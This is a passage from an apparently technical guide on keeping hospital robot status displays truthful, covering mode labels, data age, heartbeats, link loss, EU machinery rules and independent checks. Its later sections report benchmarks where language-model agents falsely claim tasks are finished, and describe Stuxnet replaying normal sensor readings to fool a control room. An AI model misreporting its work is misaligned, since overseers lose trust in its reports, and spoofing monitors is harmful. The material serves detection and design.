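The robot makes four of the eight transitions by itself. Suppose the display has only three labels, "Docked", "Moving" and "Stopped", and uses "Stopped" for both Waiting and Held. Most stops are short, so the supervisor has learned to expect a stopped robot to move off when its path clears.

Waiting and Held are the only modes that share a label, so they are the only pair to compare. The analyst checks what the display would show after each event that could happen in either mode.

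| Event | If the robot was Waiting | If the robot was Held | Same result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The obstacle clears | Moving | Stopped | No |
| The supervisor presses "resume" | Stopped, because the robot ignores it | Moving | No |
| The supervisor presses "stop" | Stopped | Stopped | Yes |
| Two minutes pass | Stopped | Stopped | Yes |

The supervisor cannot predict what a "Stopped" robot will do, because two events have different results depending on whether the robot is Waiting or Held. The only transition the supervisor cannot see is the one from Waiting to Held after two minutes, because the label stays the same. The supervisor expects the robot to leave when someone moves the bed blocking its way, but it stands in the empty corridor with its blood samples until someone presses "resume".

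The shared label can also hide a more dangerous error. Before a porter moves an obstacle from in front of a Waiting robot, the supervisor presses "stop" as a precaution. The label already reads "Stopped", so it looks the same whether or not the command arrived. If the network lost the command, the robot will drive off when the porter clears the path. It matters whether a stationary machine can restart by itself. In a near miss reported by WorkSafe WA, two mine trucks drove forward as operators tried to board them.

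Removing the two-minute rule would eliminate the invisible automatic transition, but the supervisor still could not tell whether a "stop" command had worked. Separate labels for Waiting and Held solve both problems, as long as the label shows the robot's actual mode.

Four modes are easy to compare by hand, but a robot with ten independent on/off settings has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Engineers therefore use software to search larger systems.

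This step finds states that look alike, but it doesn't test whether anyone will notice a difference that the display shows. The *Royal Majesty*'s GPS receiver would have passed because its small screen distinguished satellite positions from dead reckoning. The map at the console would have failed because it looked the same in both cases. This check would also have missed Robot 7's reroute, since the robot was in Driving mode before and after it. The operator's diagram is the analyst's estimate of what operators have learned, so real operators may expect something else.

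### Step four: collect the requirements that already exist

An analyst can start from an existing list of requirements. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, by researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center and the University of Manchester, sorts 361 requirements from 14 sources into six categories and 21 subcategories. The sources include standards from NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the International Organization for Standardization. "System Status Visibility" has 35 entries, and "Robot Mode Change Notification" has ten.

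In the example for system status, the robot should report its projected future state as well as its present one, such as remaining battery power against the distance still to travel, with the uncertainty in that estimate. If a hospital robot reports only "battery 22%", the supervisor has to work out whether it will get back. In the example for mode changes, the robot must notify the operator of "mode changes of any safety-critical operations", but the designer has to decide which changes are critical. A designer might see the move from Waiting to Held as routine, even though it can strand a patient's samples.

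An analyst can sort a draft specification's requirements into the 21 subcategories and see which are empty. The published sources also have gaps. The researchers tested the taxonomy on 448 further requirements from 19 other sources, and 412 fitted an existing subcategory. Only one of the 448 concerned recovery from failure, three concerned starting or restarting the robot, and four concerned overriding it or shutting it down. The researchers see this as a real gap in how people specify these systems, but the choice of sources must explain part of it, since the original 361 requirements included 11 on failure recovery. None of the second set's healthcare requirements dealt with notifying anyone of a mode change, so a hospital that borrowed only from those documents would miss the problem with "Stopped".

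The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation described earlier, sets binding requirements that apply from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive. Products placed on the market under the directive before then can stay on sale. The regulation excludes road vehicles, aircraft and seagoing ships that fall under other rules, so it would not cover most of the machines in the accidents described above, but it does cover indoor delivery robots. Two points in Annex III, its list of essential health and safety requirements, bear directly on operators' beliefs.

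Point 1.1.6(g) concerns machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate at varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, such machinery must communicate what it plans to do and why, in terms its operators can understand. After a reroute, "Taking the south corridor because a bed is blocking the north one" would meet that duty better than "Delivering to Ward 4", which gives neither the new route nor the reason. But the manufacturer of a robot whose route planner never learns could argue that the point does not apply because the robot's logic is not self-evolving.

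The stated purpose of point 1.1.6, on ergonomics, is to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. It also tells manufacturers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A manufacturer that met (g) by making the supervisor read a constant stream of plans would therefore go against another part of the same point.

**Point 3.2.4**, quoted earlier, applies to autonomous mobile machinery whether or not it learns. It entitles a supervisor to alerts and "a complete and accurate view" of the machine, and requires that the machinery be unable to operate while its supervisory function is inactive. Robot 7's map would be hard to defend as accurate, because the route line was wrong for the 40 seconds that mattered. But the point sets no maximum age for the information, so a manufacturer has to choose a limit and justify it.

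"Complete" is harder to apply. Read literally, it could require the amount of information that the CSIRO study describes as excessive. A workable interpretation is that the view must contain every fact the supervisor needs to make decisions, at the time they need it. Step one produces a list of these facts and when they are needed. The regulation does not state this interpretation, but a manufacturer with such a list can at least explain what it left out and why.

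The European Union also requires a control that performs several actions to show clearly which one it will perform. This would apply to a "resume" button that has different effects in different modes. Each position of a mode selector must correspond to a single mode, but that rule covers only modes that people select, so designers still need to look for transitions that the robot makes by itself. The regulation also sets recording requirements, which belong with the design of logs.

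### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was also due to apply to AI that performs a safety function in a machine, such as a vision system that detects people, so manufacturers would have had to satisfy two overlapping laws. In 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which makes the Machinery Regulation the main technical law for such systems. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a French explanation of the change.

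The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for high-risk AI exist under that regulation, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to show that they comply. Annex III's existing requirements, including points 1.1.6(g) and 3.2.4, still apply from January 2027.

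In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation objects that the change leaves workers without equivalent AI-specific protection until the new requirements arrive. It argues that standards can explain how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one. The Omnibus weakens the objection about delay because it also postponed the AI Act's own high-risk rules for AI in products to 2 August 2028, so leaving machinery under the amended Act would not have brought those rules in any sooner.

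The confederation's position on the content is better supported, since nobody yet knows exactly how the Commission will carry over each requirement. One requirement is human oversight, which includes enabling the people in charge to understand a system's limits and guard against relying on it too much. A hospital that wants this guaranteed before 2028 may have to write it into the purchase contract.

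Like interviews, rules and published requirements mostly cover problems somebody has already thought of. A designer can learn from them that a robot should announce its planned actions, but not that a particular hospital's cleaners phone the control room before they mop.

### One finished entry

For a robot's route, the four steps together would produce an entry like this:

- **What the supervisor must know:** the route that the robot intends to follow now.
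- **Decisions it supports:** whether to tell staff that a corridor is clear, and whether to stop the robot.
- **When it matters most:** from the moment the supervisor declares a corridor clear until the work there ends.
- **How the belief could become false:** the robot reroutes without a message, the message arrives late, the display keeps an old route after losing contact, or the supervisor is looking at another robot.
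- **What the mode label reveals:** nothing, because the robot is in Driving mode before and after a reroute.
- **Legal basis in the EU:** point 3.2.4, and point 1.1.6(g) if the robot's logic falls within it.
- **Time available:** 40 seconds in Robot 7's case, including the time the supervisor needs to read the message and the robot needs to stop.

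## Making status reports match the robot's actual state

A late message or an old route on the display can mislead a supervisor about where a robot is going. These reporting faults can affect any value a robot sends.

### From sensor to screen

A robot's position passes through five steps before the supervisor sees it, and each step can make it false.

| Step | What should happen | How the report can become false |
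|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A laser scanner measures the distance to the walls | Dust on the scanner distorts the distances |
| State estimate | Software matches the distances to a map | Two corridors have the same shape, and the software picks the wrong one |
| Message | A program writes the position, speed and mode into a message | The program copies in the speed the robot was told to drive at, not its measured speed |
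| Network | The hospital's wireless network carries the message | The message arrives late, out of order or not at all |
| Screen | The map redraws the robot's dot | The map freezes, or keeps the last position after messages stop |

The last three faults can occur even when the robot has located itself perfectly, so testing the sensors will not reveal them. An engineer can test the whole chain by pushing a robot past a mark on the floor and timing the delay before the dot passes the same point on the map.

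### Reporting effects instead of commands

When the supervisor presses "stop", the display could change to "Stopped" when the command is sent, when the robot receives it, when the motors switch off, or when the robot is no longer moving. The supervisor needs to know that the robot is no longer moving, and only a measurement can show that. Changing the display any earlier means assuming that the command worked. A lamp at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had this problem in 1979. It showed only that a valve had been signalled to close, when the valve was stuck open.

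The display should show "Stopping" until the measurement arrives, and warn the supervisor if it does not arrive within a few seconds. A porter about to move a bed from in front of the robot can then wait for "Stopped".

The measurement should also reflect the reported state as directly as possible. Wheel sensors count turns, so they read zero if a robot slides down a wet ramp with its wheels locked. They also show movement if the wheels spin while the robot is stuck against the leg of a bed. Comparing successive positions from the laser scanner would catch both errors.

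### How old a position can be

Suppose each hospital robot sends its position once a second, the network takes 0.3 seconds to deliver it, and the screen redraws every 0.5 seconds. A position on the map is at its oldest just before the next one replaces it. The robot took the next measurement a second later, the network needed 0.3 seconds to deliver it, and the screen may have taken another 0.5 seconds to show it:

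- 1.0 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.8 seconds;
- 1.8 seconds × 1.5 metres per second = 2.7 metres.

The dot can therefore be 2.7 metres behind the robot even when everything is working. Halving each term shows which improvements are worth making.

| Change | Greatest age | Greatest error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 s | 2.7 m | |
| Report every 0.5 s | 1.3 s | 1.95 m | 0.75 m |
| Redraw the screen every 0.25 s | 1.55 s | 2.33 m | 0.38 m |
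| Cut the network delay to 0.15 s | 1.65 s | 2.48 m | 0.23 m |
| All three | 0.9 s | 1.35 m | 1.35 m |
| Halve the robot's speed instead | 1.8 s | 1.35 m | 1.35 m |

More frequent reports help most and are probably the cheapest change, since the whole fleet would send 24 short messages a second instead of 12. A faster network helps least and may cost the most. Slowing the robots down achieves as much as the three technical changes together, so it is a sensible temporary measure when the network is poor. A single lost message adds a full second and raises the greatest error to 4.2 metres.

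In *K-AoI*, Tian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) multiply age by speed in the same way to measure how far a robot arm is from its on-screen copy. They tested seven simulated network conditions, sending messages every 200 milliseconds. On a perfect network, the age stayed below 199 milliseconds 99% of the time, and nearly all of it came from the gap between messages. On a simulated satellite link, that limit rose to 1,442 milliseconds.

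### Stamping each value with the time of measurement

These sums need to start when the sensor took the measurement. Systems often timestamp a value later, which makes it look fresher than it is.

Pilots have had this problem with weather radar. A cockpit image combines scans from many radars, and its age label gives only the time since the provider assembled it. *SA-017* (2012), an NTSB safety alert, describes a fatal 2010 helicopter crash near Brownsville, Tennessee, in which the pilot's display labeled the image about one minute old when the weather it showed was about five minutes old. The gap between labeled and actual age can reach 15 to 20 minutes. According to *Weather Product Latency Versus Data Age*, users generally allow for the time since the image was labeled but are less likely to consider how old the data already was at that point.

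A robot can mislead its supervisor if it stamps a sighting of a person with the time its software finished analysing the image rather than the time the camera captured it. *Zephyron* (2026), a design for a solar-assisted mobile robot, would prevent this by timing every step from capture to display and linking each result to its source image.

The robot's clock and the control room's clock must also agree. If the robot's clock is one second fast, a position that is 1.8 seconds old appears to be only 0.8 seconds old. *Zephyron* therefore requires an estimate of the clock difference and its uncertainty. Without one, the display can show only the time since the message arrived, and should label it that way. Tian and colleagues measured age from arrival, so their figures leave out the time each message spent in transit.

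The display should show the age directly, as in "4 seconds old", so that the supervisor doesn't have to work it out from clock times, and should mark the value as stale once it passes a set limit. The Machinery Regulation leaves this limit to the manufacturer, who can derive it from the decisions the supervisor has to make. If the supervisor has to know which corridor a robot is in, and that requires a position accurate to 5 metres, the limit is 5 m ÷ 1.5 m/s = 3.3 seconds. One lost report is tolerable, because the position is still at most 2.8 seconds old. Two lost in a row could make it 3.8 seconds old, so the map should mark the dot as stale when its age passes 3.3 seconds.

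*Age of Incorrect Information for Pull-Based State Estimation of General Markov Sources* (2026) points out that an old update stays accurate if nothing has changed, while a recent one may already be wrong. Robot 7's route line was still correct after 70 seconds, when the cleaner called, and became wrong only when the robot rerouted. An age limit suits a position, which changes steadily, but a route or a mode can change at any moment. The robot should therefore send a new route or mode as soon as it changes, then repeat it at intervals in case the network loses the first message.

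The "age of incorrect information" in the title is how long a display has been wrong. Robot 7's route line had been wrong for 40 seconds when the robot reached the cleaner. No display can show this figure, because calculating it requires the true state, but an engineer can work it out afterwards from the robot's records.

### Treating silence as "unknown"

Some systems save network traffic by sending a value only when it changes. If no message arrives, the supervisor cannot tell whether the robot is still waiting at lift B or has lost its connection and driven off. The display should then show the robot's state as unknown, for example by replacing "Waiting at lift B" with "Unknown since 10:20:14, last reported at lift B".

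To tell the two cases apart, the robot can send a **heartbeat**, a short message at fixed intervals that shows it is still running and connected. The control room then needs a **timeout**, the length of silence after which it treats the link as lost.

A short timeout detects a lost link sooner but causes more false alarms. If all 12 robots send a heartbeat every second and the network loses 1% of heartbeats at random, about 432 of the 43,200 due each hour will not arrive.

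| Alarm after | False alarms in the fleet |
|---|---|
| 1 missed heartbeat | About 430 an hour |
| 2 in a row | About 4 an hour |
| 3 in a row | About one every 23 hours |

Waiting for three missed heartbeats takes a little over three seconds, which is roughly the age limit for a robot's position. The robot can travel about 5 metres in that time. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, for instance when a robot passes a metal fire door, so a hospital should measure its own losses before choosing a timeout.

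Some losses of contact are predictable. If robots lose contact whenever they ride in a lift, the alarm will sound on every trip and the supervisor will learn to ignore it. A robot could instead send "Entering lift B, expected back by 10:21:00", and the control room could raise an alarm only if the robot is late.

A heartbeat shows only that the program sending it is still running. If the radio software sends it, it will continue after the navigation software has frozen. The navigation software should therefore send the heartbeat itself and include the time of its latest measurement.

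The robot also has to check the link, because it may need to act if it loses contact with the control room. The European Union requires remote-controlled machinery to stop automatically and immediately if it detects no "validation signal" within a specified time. Again, the manufacturer has to choose the time.

### What a robot should do when the link drops

A remotely driven vehicle that stops at once when it loses its link can cause an accident on a road. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, started simulations from about 186,000 moments in drone recordings of a straight city street, each with one vehicle following another. In each simulation, the vehicle in front lost its link to its remote driver and braked to a standstill. The table gives the share of starting moments that led to a rear-end collision, as a range because they used two models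 of how the following driver brakes.

| Following driver's reaction time | Normal emergency braking | Half as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 8–9% | 1% |
| 2 seconds | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 seconds | 65–86% | 37–83% |

These percentages can't be read as crash rates, because many of the starting moments come from the same pair of vehicles a fraction of a second apart, and the simulation does not model how often links fail. But they are high enough to show that braking is not always safe. Gentler braking is also risky, because it doubles the stopping distance. From 50 km/h, the vehicle would need about 56 metres to stop instead of 28, with nobody watching the road ahead.

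In one proposed remedy, the "free corridor", the remote driver sees the path the vehicle would follow if the link failed and has to keep it clear. This protects people in front of the vehicle but not the driver behind it, and someone can still step into the path from behind a parked van.

In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) assume that nobody can guarantee a vehicle's connection, because it depends on phone masts and network traffic that the manufacturer does not control. They propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can carry out a **minimal risk manoeuvre** without the link, which means assessing its surroundings and stopping in a way that keeps the risk low.

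The paper's example is a self-driving car that reaches roadworks it cannot handle and calls a remote operator. If the link fails halfway through, the car's only backup is the driving system that had to ask for help. The paper suggests adding a separate system whose only job is to reach a safe stop. This is easier than driving through the roadworks, but the system must still cope with the same cones, workers and narrowed lanes. The paper does not test a working version. BSI Flex 1886, a British standard, supports the idea by requiring enough self-driving ability on board for such a manoeuvre. According to the standard, stopping in a straight line is unlikely to be low-risk in many situations.

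A hospital robot steers itself, so it can keep moving unsupervised if it loses its link to the supervisor. If it stopped immediately, a collision from behind would be unlikely to be serious at walking pace, but the robot might block a fire door or hold up a lift. If it carried on to the ward, nobody could stop it remotely or tell a cleaner where it was. A compromise is to have it drive to the nearest marked waiting place and stay there until the supervisor presses "resume". The supervisor can then predict where a disconnected robot will go. The principle from the roadworks also applies, so a supervisor should not guide a robot into an area from which it could not reach a waiting place alone.

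What the robot communicates is part of the response:

- **To people nearby:** a light or spoken message that it has lost its connection and is moving to a waiting place.
- **On the supervisor's screen:** the time of the last contact, the last position, and the waiting place that the robot should be heading for. The control room has to generate this itself, because the robot can't send it.
- **After reconnecting:** the robot's current state first, then what it did while out of contact.

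Message order matters after reconnection because a robot that stored its messages for a minute may send 60 old positions at once, and the map must not show them as current. Commands can also become outdated. If the supervisor pressed "resume" during the outage and the network delivered the command later, the robot could set off with a porter standing in front of it. A "resume" command therefore needs an expiry time, but a "stop" command should not expire. The European Union requires that losing or regaining a network connection does not create a hazard. In particular, the machine must not start unexpectedly, and nothing may prevent it from stopping once someone has given the command.

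### Announcing a switch to a weaker method

Robots often have a backup for a failed sensor. If Robot 5's laser scanner fails, the robot can estimate its position by counting wheel turns from the last known point. Deliveries continue, and the map looks the same unless the failure is announced. But if the wheel count is off by 2% of the distance travelled, the robot's dot on the map will be 10 metres out after 500 metres. The robot is also already relying on its backup, so another fault could leave it lost.

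The *Royal Majesty* ran aground after a switch of this kind, which its receiver signalled with a single chirp. A robot's warning should stay on the screen while the backup is in use and should state both the cause and the consequence: "Laser scanner failed at 10:20. Position from wheels only, may be 4 metres out." Messages to other software need the same warning, so that programs that plan routes or answer lift calls do not treat the position as exact.

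A robot can also report a decline before it has to switch. Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Semantics-based Situational Awareness during Mobile Robot Deployments*, give a search robot a score between 0 and 1 for noise in its laser map:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−5(v − 1)))

*v* is the variance of the noise, a measure of how widely it scatters. The score is about 0.08 when *v* is 0.5, and 0.5 when *v* is 1. In the tests, noise halted the robot's navigation when *v* was about 1.4, which gives a score of 0.88. A warning at a score of 0.5 could therefore reach the operator while the robot can still drive itself out of the dust. The numbers depend on the hardware, so another manufacturer would have to run its own tests to find the noise level that halts its robot.

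### Comparing two sensors, and what it costs

A robot cannot report a fault that it has not detected. A scanner that mistakes one corridor for another may give a steady, precise position that is wrong. The robot can detect this error by comparing that position with one from another source, such as its wheels or radio beacons on the ceiling.

The two sources have to be independent, because two identical scanners would both misread a glass wall. When the sources disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which, so the robot should report it and slow down. A third source can often show which is wrong.

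A cross-check needs an extra sensor and also produces false alarms, because two healthy sensors never agree exactly. Suppose the difference between their readings follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a metre, and each robot compares them once a second. The fleet makes 12 × 3,600 × 8 = 345,600 comparisons in a shift.

| Alarm if they differ by more than | Chance per comparison | False alarms per shift |
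|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 4.6% | About 15,700 |
| 1.5 m | 0.27% | About 930 |
| 2 m | 0.0063% | About 22 |
| 2.5 m | 0.000057% | About one every five shifts |

A limit of 1 metre would be useless. A limit of 2 metres would cause a false alarm about every 22 minutes, or about 220 for each real fault if a real fault occurs once in ten shifts. A limit of 2.5 metres would reduce that to about two for each real fault, but the check would usually miss an error of 2 metres. That is acceptable for deciding which corridor a robot is in, but not for deciding whether it is clear of a doorway.

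Real sensors produce large errors more often than a bell curve predicts, so the true rates would be higher. A manufacturer should set the limit from recordings of healthy robots in the actual building. It can also require the disagreement to last several seconds before raising an alarm. This prevents alarms from brief glitches but delays genuine ones, and the robot travels another 1.5 metres during each second of delay.

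### Deliberately falsified reports

An attacker who controls the reports can make a failing machine look normal. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, analysed Stuxnet, malware aimed at the centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. One version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves to raise the gas pressure. The control room's screens and automatic alarms received the recording. The number of controllers Stuxnet infected and the amount of damage it did are unknown.

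A later version, which changed the centrifuges' speed, did not need a recording. It suspended the program that updated the speed readings, so any screen showing them would have kept the last normal values. Since the speed was normally constant, an unchanging number would have looked right. A time stamp added when the speed was measured would have exposed this simple deception, although an attacker could forge the stamp too.

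The best defence is a measurement that does not pass through the equipment under attack. Langner thinks staff at Natanz could have heard the centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. A second pressure sensor connected to the same controller would not have helped, since the malware could have falsified that reading too. In a hospital, the lift's own door sensor or a corridor camera on a separate network could confirm where a robot is.

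Comparing the readings with a model of normal behaviour is a weaker defence. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) notes that this can fail against a replay, because a recording of normal operation matches the model. Engineers can instead add small, secret, random movements to the robot's commands and check that they appear in the readings, since an old recording will not contain them.

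Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, tried this on a simulated robot arm that had to avoid a person's moving arm. Their detector caught 29 of 30 replayed camera feeds when the robot made the secret movements, typically after 1.23 seconds, and none when it didn't. But the movements also led to false alarms in 6 of 30 runs with no attack, compared with none without them. The method assumes that the attacker cannot see the secret signal or alter the arm's joint readings. It is not ready for a working fleet because it interrupts one normal run in five, and a hospital would do better to start with the independent door sensor or camera.

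## Checking a robot's claim that the task is done

A robot makes a **false completion claim** when it reports that a job is finished but the job is not. This can happen even if no sensor has failed and nobody has tampered with the robot. Robots driven by language and vision models make such claims in a new way, because the same model does the job and checks whether it succeeded.

Suppose the hospital fits one of its robots with an arm to put blood samples in a ward's fridge. A conventional program might report "done" once the arm has reached the shelf and the gripper has opened. *PhyAgentOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for model-driven robots, notes that a gripper can close in the right place and still miss the object. The program would then report "done" without the sample having been delivered, but an engineer who knows the program's rule can work out when this will happen.

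A model-driven robot may have no such rule. The model processes camera images, chooses the movements, decides when to stop and writes the report in ordinary sentences. If it misreads the scene, its report will repeat the mistake and read as fluently as a correct one. *RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a report that a nut was "lying flat around the peg base" from a test in which the robot had never put it there. A supervisor could easily take such a precise detail as proof that the robot had checked.

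### How often the claims are false

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) checked agents' claims of success against outcomes on 30 manipulation tasks, including setting a table, folding a T-shirt and inserting a graphics card. It tested two agents (models that act through software tools), Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra. Each agent controlled the robot through 13 interfaces. Twelve of these each paired one of six kinds of command, from joint angles to whole operations such as "pick", with one of two ways of issuing commands, either one at a time or in a program the agent wrote. The thirteenth let the agent choose.

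An attempt ended when the agent declared the task done, gave up, or ran out of turns or time. Reaching the goal did not end the attempt, so the agent had to decide when to stop. A separate program scored the result from the objects' recorded positions, and the agent never saw the score.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that ended in a completion claim | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Claims that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
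| Failed attempts that ended in a claim | 82.1% | 70.9% |

These figures cover 390 simulated attempts per agent, one for each pairing of task and interface. For Claude Code, the percentages work out to 369 claims, of which 96 were false, and 21 attempts without a claim. It succeeded in 273 attempts, or 70%. A claim raises the estimated chance of success only from 70% to 74% for Claude Code, and from 72% to 78% for Codex. The absence of a claim is much more informative, because every attempt without one failed, including all 32 of Codex's. A supervisor can send help as soon as an attempt ends without a claim, but should treat "done" as unconfirmed.

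How often an agent admits failure depends heavily on the set-up. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 25 simulated tasks and required them to state at the end whether they had succeeded. GPT-6 Astra admitted failure in 14 of its 20 failed attempts, whereas on RUIBench it claimed success in most of its failed attempts. Claude Opus 5 admitted 14 of 38 failures with one set of control software and 12 of 41 with another. Asking for an explicit yes or no may have made GPT-6 Astra more likely to admit failure, but the comparison cannot show this because the tasks and software also differed. A hospital would need to measure the rate on its own jobs.

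Better performance does not necessarily reduce the number of false claims. On five of their tasks, Sharma and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra a successful example first, which raised its average score from 53.5% to 73.0%, but 12 of 50 trials ended in a false claim with or without the example. In a RUIBench comparison, letting Claude Code write programs raised its success rate from 58% to 76%. False claims fell from 27 to 19, but the share of failures accompanied by a false claim rose from 71% to 86%.

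### Finishing a task and reporting it

A robot can also complete a job and fail to report it. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) scored task completion and reporting separately for 20 models, using 1,000 episodes in simulated houses, with tasks such as finding objects, turning things on and moving items. The models received camera images but no signal that an action had worked, and had to end each episode with a report. One score required only that the house end up in the right state, and the other also required a correct report.

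Two of the models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, reached the right state in about 40% of episodes. When success also required reporting that the task was done, Doubao scored 37.1% and InternVL 17.4%. InternVL reached the goal in 399 episodes but ran out of steps without reporting in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around. A supervisor of such a robot would send people to redo finished jobs. Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite problem and falsely reported that the task was done in about 70% of episodes.

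The researchers then told the models when an object was out of reach or a path was blocked. With this feedback, the share of episodes that Gemini 3.1 Pro finished and correctly reported rose by 13 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 made far fewer false reports but more often made no report. Its combined score rose by less than one point.

Checks on single actions helped little in RUIBench either. Bai and colleagues added automatic tests of whether each grasp and placement had worked, and ran 60 attempts with each of three arrangements:

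- with no tests, 14 of 16 failed attempts ended in a completion claim;
- when the software told the agent about failed actions, 13 of 16 did;
- when it also retried those actions automatically, 15 of 20 did.

The share of failures falsely claimed as successes fell from 87.5% to 75%, but the number of false claims barely changed because the last arrangement produced more failures. A robot can grasp and place every object successfully but still put the samples in the wrong fridge.

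Vision errors cannot explain every false claim of success. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) gave four language models control of a simulated household robot and described its surroundings to them in text. They then compared each model's final report with the state of the simulated house. DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in all 306 attempts to swap two objects but succeeded in only 75.5% of them, so about 75 of its reports were false. The researchers ran a heavily compressed version, so the full model might do better. Claude Sonnet 4 never failed in its few runs, so there is no evidence from them of how it would report a failure.

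The robot also saved each verdict in a memory that it searched before later jobs, so a false claim could become an example of how to do the job. Shaji and colleagues recommend that a person or a separate model check each verdict before the robot stores it.

### A fresh look by a separate model

In RUIBench, the agent usually had pictures that showed the failure, because the software sent it new images from every camera after each movement. Bai and colleagues later gave the last of these images and the task instructions to GPT-6 Astra in a new session with no record of the attempt. The model recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, and confirmed 95.4% and 98.7% of their true ones. Codex also runs on GPT-6 Astra, so the checker need not be a different model, and it may be enough for it to start without the history of the attempt.

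Those results cover only 23 of the 30 tasks. The researchers left out six whose outcome is hard to see in a final image, such as playing a tune, and one that neither agent completed. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) reports weaker results from tests of 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts, mostly by real robots. The best model had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, the average of the shares of successes and failures it judged correctly. Guessing would score 0.5. On the same measure, the RUIBench checker's results work out to 0.83 and 0.90.

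Models did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depended on contact between parts. When the images were unclear, they tended to answer "success", and longer reasoning did not correct this. Cropping the images to the relevant area improved the best model by about two percentage points. A checker like this could probably spot a tube on the floor, but not a fridge door left a few millimetres open.

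The checker should see the images without the robot's account. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested models that judged customer-service software agents by reading transcripts of their work. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of false successes from true ones. Giving the models the full task specification did not help. They tended to rate an attempt as complete if it ended in confident language, which false claims also contain.

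### What a checker leaves behind in 1,000 jobs

Suppose a robot does 1,000 jobs and makes true and false claims of success at the same rates as Claude Code. It claims success in 946 jobs, and about 246 of those claims (26%) are false, leaving 700 true. A checker reviews every claim and catches 70.2% of the false ones.

| | No checker | Checker rejects no true claims | Checker rejects 5% of true claims |
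|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 700 | 700 | 665 |
| False claims accepted | 246 | 73 | 73 |
| Claims rejected | 0 | 173 | 208 |
| Share of accepted claims that are false | 26% | 9.4% | 9.9% |

Even with the checker, nearly one accepted claim in ten is false. Wrongly rejecting 5% of the true claims hardly changes that share, but it adds 35 finished jobs to the cases someone has to look into. In total, there are 208 rejected claims to look into, as well as the 54 jobs that ended without a claim.

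The calculation assumes that the robot's jobs resemble RUIBench's simulated tasks, and that the checker does as well on all of them as it did on the 23 tasks with visible outcomes. It also assumes that false claims are equally likely on every job, although they are probably more common on difficult ones.

The robot's success rate matters most in judging whether its claim of success is true. On a real arm, Claude Code succeeded in only 39% of attempts at five tasks. Bai and colleagues do not report how often it falsely claimed success in those attempts, but if it still claimed success in 82% of its failures, more than half of its claims of success would be false.

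If a robot succeeded in 95% of jobs but was just as likely to claim success after a failure, it would make about 41 false claims in 1,000 jobs. The checker would accept 12 of them, which would make up 1.3% of the claims it accepted. But it would also reject 5% of the 950 true claims, so more than 60% of its rejections would be wrong.

### Measuring the end state

Some failures that a camera misses are easy to detect with other sensors. A scale under the fridge shelf can show that a tube has arrived, and a switch can show that the door has closed. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, lists joint readings, contact and force alongside vision as evidence for such checks. The check should compare measurements from before and after the job, since a tube from an earlier delivery could already be on the shelf.

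A physical check needs a rule for what counts as success, and the rule can be wrong. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) examines the automatic checkers that score robots in simulation. A "phantom success" is credit for a job the robot did not do, for example when an object only passed through the accepted position. A "silent failure" is a job that gets no credit because the rule does not cover the way the robot carried out the instruction. A fridge scale that accepted any extra weight would count a dropped glove as a delivery. A rule that accepted only the top shelf would reject a tube correctly placed on the second. Reading a barcode on the tube and waiting a few seconds for the weight to settle would prevent some of these errors.

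Sensor evidence still depends on the model's judgement if the model decides where to point the wrist camera, or reads the scale and passes on the result. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a study of software agents, describes three runs in which the agent checked its work with a test it had made itself, noticed a discrepancy, attributed it to something outside the work, and stopped. The work then failed the independent test that the agent had dismissed.

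A sensor outside the model's control avoids this. The fridge could send its weight and door readings straight to the control room over the hospital's network. The supervisor's screen would show "Reported done" when the robot's message arrived and "Confirmed" only when the fridge's readings agreed. The hospital would have to fit sensors to every fridge the robots use, so it might start with those holding samples that are hard to replace.

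### Human spot checks

People can judge outcomes that no sensor covers, but they cannot inspect every job without losing much of the robot's benefit. If a nurse inspected 20 of the 738 claims that the imperfect checker accepted, they would expect to find about two of the 73 false ones and miss the other 71.

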